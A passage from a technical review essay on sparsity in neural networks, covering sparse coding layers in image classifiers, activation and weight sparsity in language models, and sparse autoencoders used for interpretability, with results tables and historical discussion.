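1. Pass the photograph through a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wave-shaped filters, rectification and averaging. It has no learned weights, and it makes small shifts and distortions matter less.
2. Use a learned linear layer to reduce the 1,539 numbers at each of 14 × 14 positions to 256.
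3. Compute a sparse code for each position with a dictionary of 2,048 patterns, allowing no negative coefficients.
4. Average the codes over neighboring positions and classify them with two fully connected layers of 4,096 units, as in AlexNet.

They computed the code in 12 passes, each of which works like a network layer:

αₙ = ReLU(αₙ₋₁ + Dᵀ(β − Dαₙ₋₁) − λₙ)

In this formula, β is the list of 256 numbers, D is the dictionary, αₙ is the code after n passes and λₙ is a threshold. ISTA keeps its threshold fixed, so it starts with many active patterns and gradually removes them. Zarka and colleagues started with a high threshold and lowered it, so the code had few active patterns at first and gained more. After 12 passes, their method's squared error relative to the exact code was 2%, against 45% for ISTA and 23% for FISTA. Since each pass is a ReLU layer, backpropagation can adjust the dictionary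 and the final threshold to suit the labels.

The accuracies below are on ImageNet's validation images. Top-5 accuracy is 100% minus the top-5 error.

| Input to the classifier | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering transform alone | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Scattering, then three ordinary learned layers | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Scattering, then sparse code | 59.2% | 81.0% |
| Scattering, then input rebuilt from the sparse code | 56.9% | 79.3% |
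| Scattering, then sparse coding layer with an extra free matrix | 62.8% | 83.7% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 79.1% |

Only about 4% of the code's coefficients were above zero, or roughly 80 of 2,048 at each position. The code raised top-5 accuracy by almost 16 points over scattering alone, but three ordinary learned layers achieved nearly as much, so much of that gain would come from any learned layers. The sparse code was 1.4 points more accurate than the ordinary layers, and sparsity may not explain all of that difference because the two designs also differed in other ways.

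The lead over AlexNet is also less certain, because Zarka and colleagues compared their network with a later reimplementation. The single network in the original contest paper had a top-5 accuracy of 81.8%, slightly higher than the sparse code's, though its team averaged predictions over several crops of each photograph, which raises accuracy.

The row for the reconstructed input is better evidence that sparsity helped. The reconstruction has the same 256 numbers per position as the input to the sparse coding step, but classifying it gave about 14 points higher accuracy than scattering alone. The reconstruction was poor, with an error about half the size of the input. Zarka and colleagues concluded that the discarded part was mostly clutter that varies within a category and does little to identify the image's category.

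Their last change is evidence against sparse coding as an objective. They replaced Dᵀ in the formula with a separate matrix that training could set freely, much as Gregor and LeCun had done to speed up their solver. With this change, training on the labels raised top-5 accuracy by 2.7 points, but the layer's output no longer came close to minimizing the sparse coding loss.

### Sparse coding layers inside residual networks

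By the time sparse coding could compete with AlexNet, residual networks (ResNets) had overtaken AlexNet. In *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) added sparse coding to ResNets. They replaced the first convolutional layer, or in some versions every convolutional layer, with a convolutional sparse coding layer, which reconstructs its whole input from a few patterns placed at different positions. They ran only two iterations of FISTA per layer, with the sparsity penalty λ set to 0.1, and trained the network with the usual classification loss.

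They also tested an earlier sparse coding network by Sun, Nasrabadi and Tran (SCN), which encodes image patches separately. The results on ImageNet were:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Top-1 accuracy | Training speed (images per second) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 68.98% | 2,100 | 24.1 |
| Sparse coding in first layer | 11.7 | 69.47% | 1,800 | 37.6 |
| Sparse coding in every layer | 11.7 | 69.37% | 490 | 121.9 |
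| SCN | 9.8 | 70.42% | 51 | 95.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.5 | 72.83% | 1,400 | 32.3 |
| Sparse coding in first layer | 21.5 | 72.67% | 1,200 | 46.4 |
| Sparse coding in every layer | 21.5 | 72.54% | 300 | 157.7 |

The sparse coding networks scored within half a point of ResNets of the same size, but below ResNets that used the same amount of computation. A ResNet-18 with sparse coding in every layer trained more than four times as slowly as the ordinary version and used five times the memory.

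SCN is a clearer example of the same tradeoff. On CIFAR-100 it reached 80.07% accuracy with only 0.7 million weights, while ResNet-18 reached 77.82% with 11.2 million. But SCN trained at 39 images per second, compared with 1,600 for ResNet-18, and computing time was a tighter limit for most researchers than the number of weights.

The networks in the middle of the table were also not very sparse. Dai and colleagues found that 52% of the sparse coding layer's outputs were zero on CIFAR-10. Rhu and colleagues had found about the same proportion of zeros in an ordinary AlexNet without any L1 term. The experiment shows that a sparse coding layer can replace a convolutional layer, but it is a weak test of whether strong sparsity helps or hurts.

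In return, the sparse coding layers offered resistance to noise. A higher λ screens out the small accidental matches that noise produces, so Dai and colleagues could make a trained network more resistant by raising λ, without changing any weights. They added noise of different strengths to the training images, found the best λ for each strength, and fitted a line between that λ and the layer's reconstruction error. At test time, they used this line to choose λ from the reconstruction error.

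| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.54% | 44.43% | 22.73% |
| Sparse coding in first layer, λ = 0.1 | 95.20% | 50.58% | 24.98% |
| Sparse coding in first layer, λ adjusted | not applicable | 64.92% | 29.16% |

Gaining 20 points of accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images while losing a third of a point on clean ones is a real benefit, and it fits Rigamonti and colleagues' finding that sparse codes helped against strong random noise. But the method assumes the user knows the type of noise in advance, and the gains varied. For impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 51.72% to 57.48%.

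Dai and colleagues also tested adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes. With the smallest λ, the sparse network classified 0.11% of one set correctly, almost as bad as ResNet-18's 0.01%. Increasing λ raised its accuracy to 35.18%. But they had built the attacks against the network with λ at 0.1, so an attacker who knew the new setting might well have done more damage.

### Activation penalties in language models

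Language models need no human labels, but they learn from prediction errors as a supervised classifier does, with the next word of the text as the target. Researchers have recently tried activation penalties at the largest scale in these models.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, by a team at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, has the cleanest comparison. The team trained models of 0.5 to 2 billion weights with and without an L1 penalty, keeping all other settings the same. The penalty applied to the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights. Each hidden unit in these blocks multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a ReLU. If the ReLU outputs zero, the program can skip computing the other sum and the unit's contribution to the block's output.

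In the model with 1.5 billion weights, an average of 911 of the 5,632 units per block (about 16%) were active without the penalty, and fewer than 30 were active with a penalty strength of 0.00002. The team tried eight strengths on this model. At strengths up to 0.00003, accuracy on test tasks stayed essentially the same, and the training loss was at most 2% higher. Results began to get worse when fewer than 0.5% of units were active.

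| Model size (weights) | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Speed when running | Energy per token | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

Accuracy is the average score on seven tests of reasoning and common knowledge. The penalty did not improve accuracy at any model size beyond what the team considered random variation, whereas Jarrett and colleagues had found gains of 3 points. One likely reason for the difference is that these models trained on 10 to 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 20 per weight, which leaves little overfitting for a regularizer to prevent.

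At equal size, the sparse models performed as well as the dense ones, and at equal computation they performed slightly better, which had not been true of sparse coding layers. Still, a network with over 99% zeros ran only about a fifth faster, because the program has to compute the first weighted sum for every unit to find the active ones, and the rest of the model remains dense. Skipping zeros also uses a graphics card's slower general-purpose circuits instead of its specialized matrix circuits.

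Even this speedup depended on new software, a storage format the team designed to pack the nonzero values in small groups while the card is still multiplying. Earlier formats required an extra pass over the data, which cancelled much of the speedup.

Parts of web addresses and of contractions, such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to guess, activated the fewest units. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", which tell the model a lot about a passage, activated many more, as did the first few tokens of a text, when the model had little context.

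Models can also be made sparse without a penalty during training. Other groups have fitted finished models with ReLU-like units, but according to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), this often requires more training and risks making the model worse. The paper instead removed the weakest activations from finished models without retraining, and found that larger models tended to tolerate more sparsity. In the Sakana and NVIDIA experiments, the average number of active units also fell as the models grew, from 39 at 0.5 billion weights to 24 at 2 billion.

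Sparse coding has also reappeared in language models. *FactorEngram* (2026) describes a model with a memory of short word sequences, each represented as a combination of patterns from a learned dictionary. The loss is the usual prediction loss plus a weighted L1 penalty on the combination's coefficients, so that each sequence uses only a few patterns. Training adjusts the dictionary and the rest of the model together, without the alternating steps of classical sparse coding.

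### Language models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pursued weight sparsity instead, training small transformers in which most weights were zero. Many interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders on the activations of finished models, but this team wanted a model whose own calculations people could follow.

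Their training loss has no sparsity term. After each update, a hard rule keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A milder rule keeps the strongest quarter of activations at many points in the network. Gao and colleagues found that adding some activation sparsity helped, but that too much worsened the tradeoff between capability and interpretability.

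They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, fixing every other unit at its average value. They called this part a circuit and measured its size by its number of connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss.

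The quotation mark circuit had just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another identifies its type, and a later layer copies the type to the point where the quotation has to close. Removing only the units in such circuits made the model much worse at the tasks.

A circuit for counting nested brackets allowed a stricter test, because researchers could use it to predict a mistake that nobody had yet seen. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, so the circuit had also helped the researchers predict how dense models behave.

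Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicted better and had smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not yet scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

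Gao and colleagues traced much of the inefficiency to hardware. An H100 graphics card can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix circuits and about 60 trillion on everything else. Zeros in irregular positions break up the blocks of numbers that the matrix circuits need. Sparsity saved even less during training, because the method also has to compute updates for weights currently at zero to decide which ones to keep. They expect that sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, and they don't propose them as a replacement for the largest models.

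Researchers have also tried to connect sparse models to dense ones by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the quoted text with the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

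Later work looked at single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports tests on one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense language model. In the sparse models, but not the dense ones, people could state and check an explanation for a substantial share of the nonzero weights.

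## Interpretability as a reason for sparsity, then and now

Gao and colleagues made their language models sparse so that people could follow the models' calculations. Researchers who used sparsity penalties between 2006 and 2012 sometimes mentioned a similar benefit, but they mostly judged their methods by classification error.

### What researchers said sparsity was for

The most explicit list of reasons from the period comes from Glorot and colleagues, who gave four advantages of sparse representations:

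- **Disentangling.** In a dense code, almost any change to the input alters most of the numbers. If a code is sparse and also resists small changes, roughly the same units stay active when the input changes slightly.
- **Variable size.** Some inputs contain more information than others. A network could use 3 units for a photograph of a blank wall and 300 for a busy street.
- **Linear separability.** Suppose a classifier has to answer yes when exactly one of two features is present. No weighted sum of the two features with a cutoff can do this. With a separate unit for each of the four combinations, weights of 0, 1, 1 and 0 are enough.
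- **Distributed but sparse codes.** If only one of 100 units can be active at a time, the code has 100 patterns. If any five can be active together, it has about 75 million. A dense code has far more, but lacks the other advantages.

A network could have all four properties without anyone knowing what its units respond to. Glorot and colleagues also warned that too much sparsity could hurt prediction, because it reduces what a network of a given size can represent.

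Glorot and colleagues also appealed to neuroscience. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had introduced sparse coding in the 1990s as a model of the visual system, and later work estimated that 1% to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. Glorot and colleagues explained this low activity as a compromise between rich representations and the energy that neurons use to fire. Their own networks were much less sparse, with about a quarter of hidden units active on average. The energy argument also applied poorly to the graphics cards of the time, which gained little from zeros.

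Some of these texts do mention interpretation. In their 2006 paper on sparse pretraining, Ranzato and colleagues wrote that sparse codes can give a "simple interpretation" of an input as a small number of parts, such as a handwritten digit that their model rebuilt by adding up a few pen strokes. Summer school slides from the same year by Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, *Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, list a more "meaningful" interpretation among the reasons to extract features. A poster by Swersky, Tarlow and colleagues, *Cardinality Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives better classification, robustness and interpretability as the motivation for sparse features.

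But not all of these lists included interpretation. On a web page about his research projects, Ranzato gave four reasons for sparse representations: easier separation of classes, more efficient training, resistance to noise and biological plausibility.

### Sparsity as a substitute for a harder calculation

In *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*, Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun identified a technical benefit as the main advantage of sparsity in their setting. An unsupervised model should reconstruct inputs like its training data well and other inputs badly, instead of copying everything. Probabilistic models such as RBMs ensure this with the partition function, a sum over every possible input. For images of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, that sum has about 10²³⁶ terms, so training has to approximate it.

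A sparsity penalty avoids the sum. If only a few units can be active, the code can carry only limited information, so the model can rebuild only a limited range of inputs well. Training with labels doesn't need this safeguard, because a classifier can't succeed by copying its input. When researchers dropped unsupervised training, they therefore lost what this group considered the main reason for the penalty.

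The same researchers noticed that their sparse features looked like parts of objects, whereas RBM features "lack an intuitive interpretation". However, they compared the methods by how accurately each one rebuilt images for a given amount of information in the code, and by how well a simple classifier did on the codes with 10, 100 or 1,000 labeled digits per class. They did not measure how easily people could interpret the features.

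### Disentangling as a test of prediction

Among the four advantages of sparsity that Glorot and colleagues listed, disentangling is the closest to interpretability. In their review, Bengio and colleagues described the goal as separating the factors that explain the data, which in a photograph might include the object, its position and the lighting. A network with separate units for each factor would be much easier for a person to read. They expected sparsity to help find these factors because only a few matter for any one input.

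Yet they described a good representation as one that captures the explanatory factors or is useful to a supervised predictor. Neither description refers to human understanding. Their other stated reasons for learning features were to reduce the labor of designing them by hand and to make progress toward artificial intelligence.

In 2013 Bengio described a test that measured disentangling by whether a network could solve a task. He and a coauthor had constructed an artificial task that every general-purpose learning method they tried had failed, including deep supervised networks. A network could solve it when its input was already fully disentangled, but unsupervised pretraining on the raw images did not disentangle them enough, even in a network with a suitable convolutional structure.

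### Looking at filters

Researchers did look inside their networks, mainly at the first layer, whose filters have the same shape as a patch of the image and can be displayed as small pictures. Paine and colleagues described inspecting these filters as one way to ensure the quality of what a network had learned. They trained an additional autoencoder with larger filters to compare them directly with those from an earlier study. They saw what they called "interpretable patterns", such as edges in different directions and spots with contrasting surroundings.

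This was a check that training had worked, and they still judged pretraining by its effect on accuracy. Their autoencoder learned recognizable filters without a sparsity penalty, as did AlexNet and Srivastava and colleagues' dropout autoencoder. Anyone who judged networks by their first-layer filters could therefore have concluded that a penalty was unnecessary. Units in deeper layers are harder to interpret because their weights connect to other units rather than to pixels.

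### Accounts of the decline

Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Ng and Olshausen do not seem to have published a retrospective explanation of why sparsity penalties faded. Statements from the time mostly concern pretraining, and they discuss performance. In 2008, LeCun argued for unsupervised learning because labels were scarce. By 2013, Saxe and colleagues wrote in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that top results no longer required pretraining. A year later, Paine and colleagues wrote that pretraining had "fallen out of favor", and noted that most work on it predated ReLUs and simpler ways to regularize autoencoders.

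None of these passages weighs a loss of interpretability against a gain in accuracy. This is only weak evidence that interpretability was not a goal. Researchers rarely explain why they stopped using a method, and they may also have left out interpretability because they did not think sparsity provided much of it.

### Statistics and word embeddings

Other fields used sparsity to make models readable. A well-known example is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It fits a regression by minimizing

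½‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁

Here y holds the outcomes, such as each patient's blood pressure, X is a table of measurements with one column per variable, and b holds each variable's weight. If 6 of 100 weights are nonzero, a doctor can see which 6 measurements the prediction uses. Tibshirani wanted this readability as well as better predictions.

The lasso formula is the same as the sparse coding loss, with y as the input, X as the dictionary and b as the code. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) cites the lasso among the standard methods for finding sparse codes. But the lasso fits one set of coefficients to a whole dataset, so a zero coefficient removes a variable from the model for every example. This is weight sparsity, whereas sparse coding finds a new code for every input.

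Researchers studying word meanings used sparse activations and tested whether people could interpret them. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, based on the words that appear near it in text. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, but the individual numbers rarely mean anything. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to make them interpretable.

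Many of these attempts used the word intrusion test. The researchers take one position in the list and find the words with the highest values there, such as "cello", "flute", "oboe", "piano" and "violin". They add a word with a low value there, such as "gravel", and ask a person to pick the one that doesn't belong. The task is easy if the position stands for a clear concept. Guessing among the six words succeeds about 17% of the time.

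| Study | Original embeddings | Sparse embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) | 46.33% | 92.33% |
| Faruqui and colleagues (2015) | 57% | 71% |

In the 2015 study, agreement between annotators also rose from 70% to 77%. The 2012 study found that its sparse embeddings performed similarly to dense ones on two other tasks, predicting human behavior and brain scans. The sparse version was therefore much more readable with little loss of accuracy. It also allowed no negative numbers, so sparsity may not be the only reason it was more readable.

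Murphy and colleagues published this result in the year of AlexNet's win. It shows that researchers could already measure interpretability separately from performance, and that explicit sparsity could improve interpretability. But the test was hard to transfer to image networks because image patches, unlike words, are often hard to name.

### Sparse autoencoders on finished language models

From about 2021, researchers applied the same idea to the activations of large language models. Klindt and colleagues trace this work from word embeddings to a 2021 study that used sparse coding on BERT, and then to sparse autoencoders on newer language models from 2023 onward.

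Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of activations. A sparse autoencoder takes this list as its input x and computes, in the notation of Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), *SplInterp*,

z = ρ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The code z is usually much longer than x, and the columns of W_d are the dictionary. ρ can be a ReLU, in which case the loss usually includes a sparsity penalty. It can also be TopK, which keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed. This is the same as the sparse autoencoder of 2011, except for the source of the input.

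The new motive was that single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. In the example with three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1)/√5, a network with two units could use the patterns to represent three features. The first unit would be active for both the first and third features, so nobody could tell from that unit alone which was present. Sparse coding assigned the activations (2, 1) to the third pattern only.

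By 2024, researchers had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and manipulating it could make the model talk about the bridge constantly.

Jarrett, Glorot and others added an L1 penalty to the loss that trained their classifiers, so a penalty that was too strong made the classifier worse. When researchers train an autoencoder on a finished language model, the model's weights stay fixed, so the autoencoder's penalty cannot make the model less accurate.

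The tradeoff now affects the autoencoder, because a sparser code usually rebuilds the activations less accurately and so captures less of what the model uses. To measure this, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and check how much worse its predictions become. If the loss rises from 3 to 3.5, but would rise to 8 with all the activations set to zero, the autoencoder has lost about a tenth of what the layer contributed.

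Budd and colleagues showed mathematically why some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They divided the possible inputs into regions and let the autoencoder use a separate linear rule in each. The most accurate design uses different patterns in each region, so a given number in the code means unrelated things in different regions. A sparse autoencoder uses one dictionary of patterns for all inputs, which makes it less accurate but keeps each pattern's meaning constant.

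Changing the sparsity rule can also change the features learned from the same data. Costa and colleagues trained several types of sparse autoencoder on MNIST digits, each with 1,000 patterns. Most learned pen strokes, but the one with ReLUs and a sparsity penalty learned patterns that resembled whole digits. The usual one-pass encoders lack sparse coding's competition between patterns. Costa and colleagues restored it by having the encoder run matching pursuit, which picks patterns one at a time. The resulting autoencoder rebuilt the digits more accurately but required some repeated computation.

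### Features from networks with random weights

It is hard to tell whether the features from a sparse autoencoder describe what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on untrained language models.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most of their autoencoders had 64 times as many hidden units as the layer had activations, with only 32 active at a time. They compared each trained model with several random versions, including one with the model's weights from before training and one with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random input vector each time a word appeared, so that the word no longer had a consistent representation.

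An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of units, too many for people to describe by hand, so Heap and colleagues automated the scoring:

1. Find the passages of text that activate a unit most strongly.
2. Ask another language model to write an explanation of what the unit responds to.
3. Mark words in other examples, some of which activate the unit and some of which don't.
4. Ask the language model to use the explanation to tell which marks are correct.

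A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

In the random models, though, units tended to respond to one word or a few specific words. A unit that responds only to "the" is very easy to explain, so it gets a high score. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as would be expected if they represented more abstract ideas. The scoring method did not reward this difference.

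Heap and colleagues suggested that random networks may largely preserve structure already in the text, where any particular word is rare. If so, a sparse autoencoder can recover readable features from an untrained network. Coates and Ng had similarly found in 2011 that a dictionary of randomly copied image patches did almost as well as a learned one.

This is good evidence against relying on average interpretability scores, which Heap and colleagues called useful but insufficient. It is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders, because it doesn't show that features from trained models are wrong. Earlier studies also found clear differences between trained and random models, one with a single-layer language model and another with models trained on chess games.

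### Tests on practical tasks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task and, according to Budd and colleagues, found that they performed worse than linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, using labeled examples, to detect one chosen property. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were not useless but would not transform the field, and speculated that researchers had invested too much in them.

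Training directly on labels worked better than first learning sparse features without them, as it had in image recognition once labels were plentiful. But a probe can only find a property that someone has thought to look for and labeled. Sparse autoencoders may still help discover unexpected features, and a comparison with probes does not measure this use.

In a small 2026 study, *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues used labels in the autoencoder itself. They argued that sparse autoencoders often learn features that do not match human concepts, and that the L1 penalty makes these autoencoders hard to train. They removed the penalty and chose concepts such as "blond hair", "seated" and "boat" in advance. Each concept had its own block of ten numbers in the code, and the block was zero whenever a prompt did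 not mention the concept.

They trained this system on about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They could then change a character's hair from brown to blond by swapping blocks in the code, without rewriting the prompt. The change worked in every image they inspected (more than 50), including combinations absent from training. But they acknowledged that hair color may be an easy case and that other parts of the image sometimes changed too. They also did not compare their system with an ordinary sparse autoencoder on this task. The code is readable because people assigned its meanings, so the result is only weak evidence about whether sparsity alone produces readable features.

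Evidence for sparsity is stronger in the small and computationally expensive weight-sparse language models, where people could test explanations of individual circuits and weights.

### What the return shows about 2012

The return of sparse autoencoders shows that sparsity had a possible use in interpretability, which image recognition contests did not measure. It does not show that explicit sparsity objectives declined because interpretability was not yet a goal, since researchers can abandon a method when alternatives do better at its original task and revive it later when they find a new use.

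The best historical evidence for the missing-goal explanation comes from word embeddings. Researchers in that field tested whether people could understand the results, and they kept developing sparse methods through the 2010s, while builders of image classifiers mostly stopped. Other differences between the two fields weaken the comparison. Making word embeddings sparse took little computation by ImageNet standards and did not require changing how a large supervised network was trained.

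The methods for interpreting a finished network with a sparse autoencoder also existed soon after AlexNet. Ng's lecture notes described the autoencoder in 2011, and researchers could have trained one on AlexNet's activations without affecting its accuracy. This suggests that few people used sparsity for interpretation partly because there was little demand for it. But some tools were also missing, since automatic explanations depend on language models that did not exist then.

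Even a strong interest in interpretability might not have kept sparsity penalties in mainstream networks. Today's researchers have that interest, yet most of them still train language models without a sparsity penalty and add a sparse autoencoder afterward. The lack of interest in interpretability in 2012 can help explain why few people kept the penalty for its other benefits, but they already had a reason to drop it because dropout was the stronger regularizer on MNIST.
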